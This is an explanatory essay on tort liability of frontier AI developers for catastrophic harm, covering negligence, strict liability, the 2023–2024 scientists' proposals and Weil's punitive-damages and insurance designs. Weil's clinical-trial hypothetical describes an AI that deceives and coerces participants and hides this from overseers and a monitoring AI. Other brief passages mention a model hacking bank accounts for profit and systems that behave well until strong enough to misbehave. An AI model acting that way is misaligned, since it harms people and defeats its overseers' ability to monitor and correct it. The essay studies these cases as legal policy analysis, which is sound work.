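# Liability of AI developers for catastrophic harm, from the scientists' proposal to legislatures and courts, 2023–2026

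## How liability law works, and the questions a catastrophe puts to it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps cause a disaster, tort law mostly determines who must pay. This part of civil law lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible. The liability of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, became a political issue in October 2023, when leading AI scientists asked governments to hold these companies legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The scientists repeated the request in *Science* in May 2024. Legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have since drafted laws on such liability, and courts have begun to hear the first lawsuits.

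Tort law already applied to AI developers before scientists and legislators proposed new liability rules. In the United States, judges have developed it case by case, and each state has its own version. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, which binds frontier developers without any new statute. How courts will apply that duty to general-purpose models is much less certain. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project to develop principles of civil liability for AI from existing tort doctrine.

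### The test scenario

An invented disaster makes it possible to compare laws that differ in almost every respect.

A frontier developer finds in pre-release testing that its newest model can help an attacker disable critical infrastructure. The developer adds safeguards to block that use and releases the model. The safeguards fail, and extortionists use the model to shut down a hospital and a power network, demanding a ransom to restore them. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and losses reach $700 million. The extortionists have committed a crime, but the families of the dead, the hospital and the power company seek compensation from the developer, and the state considers action of its own. In this hypothetical case, the attack happens wherever the law under discussion applies.

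### Damages, penalties and duties to disclose

Public debate about AI liability often confuses damages for victims, penalties owed to the state, and the duties a company has before anything goes wrong. In the test scenario, the families claim damages. They must prove harm, and the money goes to them. A civil penalty goes to the state, usually after an attorney general or a regulator sues, and the defendant must have broken a rule. A developer might therefore owe a penalty for a false safety report that hurt nobody, but not for 60 deaths if it had broken no rule. Duties to publish a safety plan, report incidents or admit an outside auditor apply whether or not harm occurs, and they do not compensate victims.

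These mechanisms affect one another. When a company violates a statute designed to prevent the sort of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Obeying the statute is normally not conclusive evidence that the company took reasonable care, unless the legislature has decided that it should be. A law with that effect is called a liability shield. Punitive damages are a hybrid because they punish the defendant but usually go to the plaintiff. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that US courts often follow, allows them for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to the rights of others.

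Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the key near-term routes to redress because Congress has moved slowly on AI-specific legislation.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that a defendant causes by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

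When people have died, duty is usually easy to establish. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to those at risk, including strangers, so the family of a patient who had never heard of the model could sue. Judges can still rule on policy grounds that a class of defendants owes no duty, as with car dealers, who need not check that their customers have driving licences. Some people in the AI industry would like similar treatment for the makers of general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, though he accepts that courts may often have to narrow the duty to avoid suppressing useful models.

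Judges sometimes express breach with the Learned Hand formula, under which a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. *Unsettled Law* (2024) endorses the formula for harms from AI, although its explanation mistakenly reverses the inequality.

Ramakrishnan's hypothetical figures, devised for a discussion of insolvency, show how the formula works. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion. A $10 million safety regime cuts its probability from 2% to 1%, a $50 million regime cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million regime cuts it to 0.1%. The middle regime costs $40 million more than the cheapest and lowers the expected loss by a further $1 billion. The most expensive regime costs another $150 million and lowers the expected loss by another $800 million. On these numbers, a developer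 that chose either of the less expensive regimes would be negligent.

Nobody can measure such probabilities well for a new capability, however, and juries seldom attempt the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they consider only how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They hear evidence about tests, release decisions and what other companies do. Ramakrishnan argues that a court need not explain how a neural network works internally to decide this, just as it need not explain a careless driver's brain. Industry practice carries considerable weight, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), risk analysis and third-party audits as the beginnings of a standard.

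The developer's tests in the scenario are evidence of its diligence, but they also show that it knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect in using tort law to govern AI, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look for risks or disclose them.

Causation is harder for the families to prove. They must show that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its model, caused the deaths. Even if better safeguards had blocked the extortionists, the gang might have switched to a rival's model. Courts have loosened this requirement when it would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused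 it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency after a cyberattack on infrastructure if the proof of breach is strong.

Tracing harm to a model also depends heavily on records of its use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), victims have little to trace.

The requirement to prove damage limits the $700 million claim more than the claims for the 60 deaths. Tort law compensates for death, injury and broken property, but only in narrow circumstances for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without physical harm to the claimant or their property. A shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout would probably recover nothing.

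### Strict liability

Under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove a breach. If the claimant proves causation and damage, the defendant is liable no matter how much care it took.

One branch of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, the activity's social value and how common it is. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches the same conclusion because AI's creators admit they do not know what good or harm their technology can do.

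Existing doctrine does not favour the proposal. US courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. They reason that the danger of a gun lies in its improper use, not its sale. The latest Restatement also excludes any activity in common use, and dangerous capabilities will become more common as more developers reach them. Ramakrishnan also objects on policy grounds that the rule would give developers a reason to withhold useful abilities, because they would be liable for all the harm from a general-purpose model while its benefits go largely to others. A legislature could override the doctrine, but it would have to decide which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous, when some, such as finding weaknesses in software, help defenders as well as attackers.

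Weil replies that negligence compares one precaution with another and therefore cannot cover a danger that no known precaution would remove. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument under current law. The dispute does not affect the test scenario, because the developer there knew of the capability and had safeguards to choose between.

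The other branch is product liability, which holds commercial sellers liable for harm from defective products. According to an essay in Lawfare, its strict form arose in the mid-twentieth century, when mass production meant that buyers no longer knew how goods were made. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists defects in manufacture, design and accompanying information. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as one badly made bottle, so the idea fits poorly where a whole product line behaves the same way.

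Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, which is close to the Hand formula, the claimant must show that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, typically by pointing to a safer alternative at an acceptable cost. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan describes this as arguably the only one of the two that is truly strict. The families in the scenario would do better with the risk-utility test, because they could argue that stronger safeguards were available, and because the consumer-expectations test is awkward to apply to patients who were never consumers of the model.

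A product is also defective if its seller failed to warn adequately of a foreseeable danger. Many courts presume that the user would have heeded a proper warning. That presumption helps a careful customer, but not the family of someone killed by an extortionist who used the product.

Product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes, so it would not apply if the extortionists had stolen the model from the developer's servers. Negligence would still apply. Whether software is a product at all remains unsettled in most states. Claimants plead several theories at once. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit against xAI over sexually explicit deepfakes that combines claims of design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn and negligence.

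### When a criminal or an autonomous system stands in between

Foreseeable harm is harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated. Courts use foreseeability to decide whom a duty protects and where responsibility ends, a limit that lawyers call proximate cause.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability is very hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce and a user cannot predict which steps an AI agent will choose. But courts do not ordinarily require a defendant to foresee the exact mechanism of an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from experts and from the companies themselves will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly notes that several AI chief executives have predicted catastrophe, which makes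 it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. *Acting with AI* also raises the harder problem of how to divide fault among a developer, a user and whoever adapted the model in between.

A third party's crime does not automatically free the developer from liability. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct to prove that the misconduct was highly unusual or extraordinary and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. A companion instruction on deliberate wrongs and crimes, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), also puts the burden of proof on the defendant. Under a third instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a defendant cannot avoid liability just because someone else also contributed substantially to the harm.

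Under the Restatement, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a possessor of anthrax owed a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing.

That reasoning fits the test scenario closely, since the developer's own tests had identified the danger. Its lawyers would argue that a user who defeats the safeguards breaks the chain of causation. They would also cite the gun cases, in which some courts have shielded manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. Foreseeability is a flexible concept, so courts in different states could well reach different decisions about the same attack.

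When a model causes harm on its own, there may be no criminal to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. A model cannot be sued, and California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or did not cause the harm. In the cases Ramakrishnan examined, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, not that dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. He does find a gap where the loss is purely financial. If a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the developer owes no duty under existing negligence doctrine, and nobody is liable.

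### The five questions

Each law or ruling has to answer the same five questions about the test scenario.

1. Who can sue? The families, the hospital and the power company might all have a claim, or only an attorney general might. A statute without a private right of action, meaning a right for injured people themselves to sue, leaves them to ordinary tort law.
2. On what standard? The developer may be liable only if it was careless, or only if its product was defective, or regardless of fault. A statute may instead ask whether it broke a specific rule.
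3. With what proof? Victims know little of what happened inside the company, so it matters who bears the burden of proving breach and causation, and whether a court can order the developer to hand over its test results.
4. For which losses? Some laws count only deaths, injuries and property damage, and some apply only above a harm threshold, a number of deaths or an amount of damage at which an event counts as catastrophic.
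5. Up to what sum? A statute may cap the amount, and judges sometimes limit liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate. Without any cap, a developer still cannot pay more than its assets and insurance allow, and one that falls short of the harm it caused is judgment-proof.

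## What the scientists asked for in 2023 and 2024

In early 2023, liability was a minor item among AI scientists' public demands. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has collected more than 31,000 signatures for the letter. The letter also listed "liability for AI-caused harm" among the things a system of AI governance would need, alongside auditing and public funding for safety research, but did not specify who would be liable, to whom or on what standard.

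Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on deep learning. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Bengio (2023) mentioned liability once, in a parenthesis, as one of the incentives that might make AI developers act with care. He made detailed requests for licences, independent audits, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and criminal law against systems with dangerous capabilities.

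### The October 2023 preprint

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, devoted one sentence to AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Three of the 24 authors, Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, had won the Turing Award. Most of the others were computer scientists, but they also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who studies AI governance.

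The scientists asked regulators to make the developers and owners of frontier models legally accountable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". They also asked for national and international safety standards that depend on what a model can do. They wanted both measures to counter the incentive that competition gives companies to neglect safety. A company that does so can keep the profits and leave society to bear the harm, as manufacturers do when they cut costs by releasing waste into rivers. If the company has to pay for the harm, neglect becomes less attractive.

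Under this wording, a developer would answer only for harms that a reasonable company could have anticipated and had reasonable means of preventing. This is close to negligence, although neither that word nor "liability" appears in the passage.

The scientists did not expect accountability to be enough for the most capable systems. The outcomes they feared included human extinction, after which no court could order compensation. If a model might circumvent human control, they wanted governments to be ready to license or pause its development, restrict access to it, and require security that could withstand state hackers.

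Some companies had already complained of high compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks" from such rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023), a news report on the preprint.

### The version in *Science*

The peer-reviewed version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. It kept the phrase "reasonably foreseen and prevented" and added three points. It asked regulators to clarify existing law, counted harm from systems whose behaviour developers cannot predict as foreseeable, and proposed liability for safety claims that turn out to be false.

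The paper now had 25 authors. The University of Oxford's press release for it, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, lists Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao as the legal scholars and social scientists in the group. The release does not include liability among the priorities, and Hadfield's comments in it are about a different request, that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Liability was therefore a secondary part of the scientists' programme, and the paper gives it only a few lines.

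The first addition asks regulators to "clarify legal responsibilities that arise from existing liability frameworks". The 2023 request could be read as a call for a new liability regime. The *Science* version starts from the responsibilities developers already have and treats their content as unclear. This is a modest request, and a legislature could meet part of it by settling a single disputed point, as California did when AB 316 barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

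In the United States, however, regulators can do only part of this, because judges define the duty of care. Regulators can publish safety standards, which courts may then use as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

### Harm from systems that nobody can predict

A developer sued because its model did something unexpected will naturally argue that it could not have foreseen the behavior. This is plausible because the *Science* paper describes capabilities that appear without anyone programming them and that developers often discover only after deployment. If developers were liable only for specific acts they could have foreseen, a company that understood its model less would be safer in court.

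Bengio and colleagues close off that defence by including harms that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". This wording focuses on the company's decision to deploy the model instead of what the model did. Suppose a company releases an AI agent that is good at finding flaws in software. It cannot predict whether the agent will break into a bank, but it knows that the agent is able to and that its tests cannot guarantee that it won't. A break-in is then a foreseeable result of the release, even if nobody foresaw the particular break-in, and the company cannot excuse itself by citing uncertainty that should have made it cautious.

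This largely restates existing doctrine on foreseeability, but it matters that AI scientists put it in writing. If a defendant's expert testifies that nobody can predict what a large model will do, the claimant's lawyers could now answer that leading experts regard this unpredictability as a ground for liability.

The clause covers only "powerful" systems, and the word "foreseeably" still excludes kinds of harm that nobody had reason to consider. It also applies only to deployment, so it adds nothing about models that are stolen or that cause damage during testing, although the general phrase "harms from their models" could cover both.

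The word "prevented" is harder to interpret. A developer that cannot predict its model's behaviour may not know which safeguard would help, but it can always decide not to release the model. If courts count that as a reasonable way to prevent harm, almost any harm from a released model was preventable, and the standard comes close to strict liability. If they count only known safeguards, a developer that used all of them would not be liable, even if it knew they were inadequate. Bengio and colleagues did not choose between these readings, but other parts of their paper favour the stricter one. They refuse to treat powerful new systems as "safe unless proven unsafe" and want large safety margins where a decision depends on a system not crossing a red line.

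### Safety cases and evaluations

Bengio and colleagues want frontier AI developers to make safety cases, as companies already do in aviation, medical devices and defence software. They define these as "structured arguments with falsifiable claims supported by evidence". A safety case identifies the hazards, describes the measures against them, shows that the system will not cross certain red lines and models possible outcomes. They want developers to do this because existing tests can easily miss problems and governments may not acquire the expertise to find them quickly enough.

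Outside auditors would have deep access to a model from the start of its development and would look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The developer would then argue in its safety case that the risks stay within limits set by the government. Officials would employ experts and auditors to assess the argument and run independent tests. Governments would "hold developers liable if their safety claims are later falsified".

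This last step makes the developer's own statement the standard. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury has to work out what a careful company would have done. Here, a court could start by comparing what the developer claimed with what happened. This resembles a warranty, which binds a seller to a promise about the goods even if the seller was careful.

Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in the lab may manage it in a slightly different setting. A safety case based on reassuring test results can therefore be wrong even if the developer did the tests well. On a literal reading of the *Science* paper, the developer bears that risk.

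A safety case would also help victims prove their claims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many laboratories disclose so little about their safety measures, testing and governance that it is difficult to verify safety claims or establish liability. A compulsory safety case would put much of this information in writing before an accident. As Ramakrishnan pointed out, fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from looking for risks. A compulsory safety case would reduce this problem, because a company that has not looked for risks cannot make a convincing case.

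Liability would depend largely on how developers phrased their claims. A claim that safeguards will stop users from attacking power networks is false as soon as one user succeeds, but a claim that the chance of a successful attack is below 1% a year may still be true after an attack, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Developers who feared liability would therefore have good reason to state probabilities. A court would then have to ask whether the estimate was honest and competent, which is again a question about reasonable care.

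The proposal is also unclear about what a developer would owe for a false claim. It might be a civil penalty, even if the claim hurt nobody, or damages to the people it hurt. Bengio and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on developers to show that a system is acceptably safe, but they do not ask courts to presume breach or causation in a lawsuit.

### What the request left open

Neither paper states whether a developer should be liable without fault. Both use the phrase "reasonably foreseen and prevented", which suggests fault, and Bengio later described liability in those terms. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) had supported SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. After the veto, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio said that companies should expect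 lawsuits if they do not act reasonably given the current understanding of the risks. He saw an advantage in a rule that gives companies an incentive without telling them exactly how to develop AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that fault-based liability is not enough. Fault will be difficult to trace and assign, he says, because AI systems are complex and poorly understood and many parties may contribute to a dangerous result. He would treat uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) as abnormally dangerous unless its developer has a safety case. A developer with a safety case would thus have a safe harbour from strict liability, an arrangement that Bengio and colleagues did not propose. Aguirre also wants executives to be personally liable, because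 lawsuits take years and the resulting fines may be too small to matter to large companies.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter contained only four words on liability. In July 2026 the institute turned the strict approach into a model bill for US states (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and make its developer liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that company could then seek a share from the others.

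The scientists also did not say who should be able to sue. In both papers, regulators hold developers accountable. Neither paper mentions lawsuits by victims or defines "owners," a term that might cover a company that buys a model or a company that buys its developer. The model bill is more specific about enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's one-page summary lists civil penalties sought by the attorney general, a private right of action that includes class actions, and six years to sue after discovering the injury. The bill would also prevent developers from forcing victims into private arbitration.

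Neither paper mentions a cap on damages or the possibility that a developer could not pay. In a social media post, Bengio (2025) described liability insurance for AI developers as a potentially excellent "market-based incentive" and "an option worth considering". The *Financial Times* article he linked to had a stronger headline, "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". Nuclear operators generally have to carry insurance against accidents, and many countries cap what they owe, but Bengio did not address a cap in the post.

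Insurance guarantees victims some money only if the developer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a group advising California, whose draft suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that owes nothing has little reason to buy cover. Experts also disagree on whether premiums would make developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in Lawfare, doubt that insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that rewards companies for reducing them, while a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues the opposite. There is little evidence either way so far because the market is new.

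The liability passages in the two papers also do not distinguish between a developer that runs a model on its own servers and one that publishes the weights. In December 2023, Bengio told a Senate forum that removing the safety protections from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, had taken only a small effort and a few hundred dollars (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be released in this way, but he made no proposal on liability. Under the scientists' wording, a claimant could argue that a developer who publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards, and can prevent it only by not publishing. The developer could reply that a model altered by a stranger is no longer one of "their models".

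### The request applied to the test scenario

In the test scenario, the developer knew from its own tests that the model could help an attacker disable critical infrastructure. The harm was therefore foreseeable, and under the October 2023 wording the remaining dispute would be whether the developer could have prevented it. The developer would point to the safeguards it added, and the families would reply that better ones were available or that it should not have released the model. They would have much the same argument in an ordinary negligence suit.

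The clause on unpredictable systems adds little to these facts. It would matter more if the testers had found nothing and the extortionists had discovered the capability after the release. The developer would then say that it could not have known about the capability. The families could answer that scientists had been warning since at least 2023 about AI systems that break into computers, and that the developer released a powerful model knowing that its tests could not rule out this capability. A court that accepted the scientists' reasoning would reject the developer's defence, but it would still have to decide whether the harm was preventable.

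A safety case would change the dispute more. Before release, the developer would have had to explain why its safeguards would hold against people like the extortionists. If it had claimed that the safeguards would block attacks on infrastructure, the 60 deaths would show that the claim was false, and the government could hold the developer liable without proving carelessness. The scientists did not say whether any of the money would go to the families, the hospital or the power company, or where it would come from if the developer could not pay the $700 million.

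## Legal scholars' designs for liability at catastrophic scale

The scientists left open what should happen when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Legal scholars who write about AI developers mostly agree that the problem is serious, but they disagree about whether better liability rules can solve it or governments must regulate before harm occurs.

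### Why ordinary liability deters too little

The threat of damages makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The developer can lose at most its $50 billion, so it expects to pay 1% of that, or $0.5 billion.

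In a hypothetical example, a precaution that costs $2 billion would halve the chance of disaster and save society $5 billion in expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a developer that omitted it would be negligent. But the precaution would lower the developer's own expected payment by only $0.25 billion, which gives the developer 5% of the incentive it should have. A developer that cares only about its own money would not buy it. In general, when the harm exceeds a company's assets, its incentive to reduce the chance of that harm shrinks in proportion.

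Once damages would bankrupt a company, liability gives it no further reason to limit the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property and the other $5 trillion. If the developer must pay regardless of fault, either disaster ruins it, so it will choose whichever release is more profitable. After a first disaster, a company that expects a judgment it cannot pay has little left to lose, so it may gamble on even riskier projects that could earn enough to keep it in business.

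In the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Weil adds that lawsuits would also be impossible after a catastrophe that people survived but that left no working courts. In the abstract of his law-review article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he claims that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible.

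That claim depends on how likely such scenarios are, and the best available estimates are expert opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers warn that these figures are averages of the panel's beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe also covers harms for which nobody could claim damages, such as the collapse of democracy, so the percentages cannot directly replace the 1% in the calculation. The panel judged AI users and the public most exposed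 to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues call that mismatch a form of moral hazard.

### Strict liability for frontier development

Gabriel Weil has the most developed proposal for making liability work at catastrophic scale. It combines strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave there in February.

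Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that making AI developers pay for harm after it happens is a better way to charge them for risk than taxing them beforehand. He contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, which governments can tax because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of it, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he argues, nobody can measure how much risk a laboratory adds with each decision, but victims will often be able to trace harm to a particular system.

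Weil uses driving to illustrate a gap he sees in negligence law. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, so a company that followed best practice would escape liability even if its engineers knew its safeguards were unlikely to hold. If the company had to pay regardless, it would have a reason to delay the release or try to develop new safeguards.

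Ramakrishnan's reply that a release can itself be negligent answers the first half of this argument. It is weaker against the second half, because a court will seldom blame a developer for failing to invent a new technique. On this point van der Merwe and colleagues are closer to Weil. They think strict liability gives especially clear incentives to go beyond what regulators require, although negligence can have some of the same effect where industry standards are stricter than regulation.

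Weil also thinks existing doctrine leaves more room for his proposal than critics allow. In an online reply to one of them, he points out that very few organisations have the computing power to train frontier models, so the activity is plainly not in common use. A court would then have to decide whether a large risk remains when everybody takes reasonable care. The argument about common use would weaken as dangerous capabilities spread, and some bills in Congress would settle the matter by statute. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends a narrower version, with strict liability for only some AI harms and lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

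However, strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, and Ramakrishnan argues that it makes the problem worse. In his example of three safety regimes, the possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion, but the developer has only $5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer's costs would be as follows.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment to victims | Total cost to the developer |
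|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The basic regime is the cheapest for the developer, but the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better than strict liability because a company that spends more on safety may convince a jury that it took reasonable care, and so owe nothing. He adds that the company's lawyers could use that prospect to persuade managers to spend more on safety, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

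On his figures, the effect is small. A developer that would always lose in court with the basic regime does better with the advanced one if it thinks that regime would give it more than a 60% chance of winning. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million before anybody sues, more than the total cost of the basic one, so it would not be worth adopting even if it guaranteed victory in court. Negligence therefore gives somewhat better incentives than strict liability when a company cannot pay, but neither rule produces the care that the Hand formula requires.

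### Punitive damages for near misses

An uninsurable catastrophe could leave a developer unable to pay damages, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil proposes that courts use smaller, earlier cases, in which the developer is still solvent, to make it pay for having risked such a catastrophe.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, because a system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion.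 Weil would have the court divide that sum among the victims as punitive damages, or $20 million each.

In the test scenario, the families could use the same argument. A developer worth $50 billion could pay damages for the sixty deaths and $700 million in losses, but the same model might have shut down many power networks at once. If a jury put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, more than the actual losses.

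Current law is an obstacle to such awards, because courts require outrageous conduct for punitive damages and worry about due process when an award is a high multiple of the actual harm. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, Weil concedes that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. He adds that courts could not easily change these rules for AI alone, whereas they could extend strict liability to AI without affecting other activities. He thinks state courts have the power to make the change, but that it is more likely to come through legislation.

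Another objection is that juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, whenever they decide how strict a safety rule should be, and that they have to make it earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. The point about information is fair, but the jury's task is harder. A regulator can require a cheap precaution once it knows that the risk is substantial, while a jury has to choose a number. In the test scenario, choosing 0.2% instead of 0.1% would cost the developer another $1 billion.

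The scheme also depends on how many near misses come before a catastrophe. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten they probably cannot. For the $50 billion developer that risks $1 trillion of harm, 100 near misses per catastrophe would require punitive damages of $10 billion in each case. Ten would require $100 billion, twice what the developer has. Nobody knows which ratio is realistic. It could be very low for the danger that worries Weil most, a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

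Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warning shots without preventing the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion below his summary. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This limit is sensible in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate that reduction.

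### Compulsory insurance

Weil's third proposal would require a developer, before deploying a dangerous model, to have either liability insurance, in an amount that rises with the model's measured capabilities, or enough capital to insure itself. A company whose managers underrate the risk would still have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake. This addresses a worry about tort law that van der Merwe and colleagues describe as a version of the winner's curse. The companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that misjudge the danger, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who do not expect one.

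Insurance cover has to be very large to correct a developer's incentives. In the example of the $1 trillion disaster, the $2 billion precaution pays for itself only if the developer and its insurers could together pay out at least $400 billion, and if the insurers lower the premium by the full amount that the precaution saves them. Insurers normally cap what they will pay, and they have strong reason to set a low cap for a risk this uncertain.

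However, some insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most businesses' liability policies as assumed to cover AI because they do not mention it. CSIS expected insurers to exclude some or all uses of AI when those policies came up for renewal. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, while a few specialist insurers and many start-ups offer to cover them. Both papers describe insurance in general and do not show that anyone would insure a frontier developer against a catastrophe. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public information whether frontier developers had liability insurance at all.

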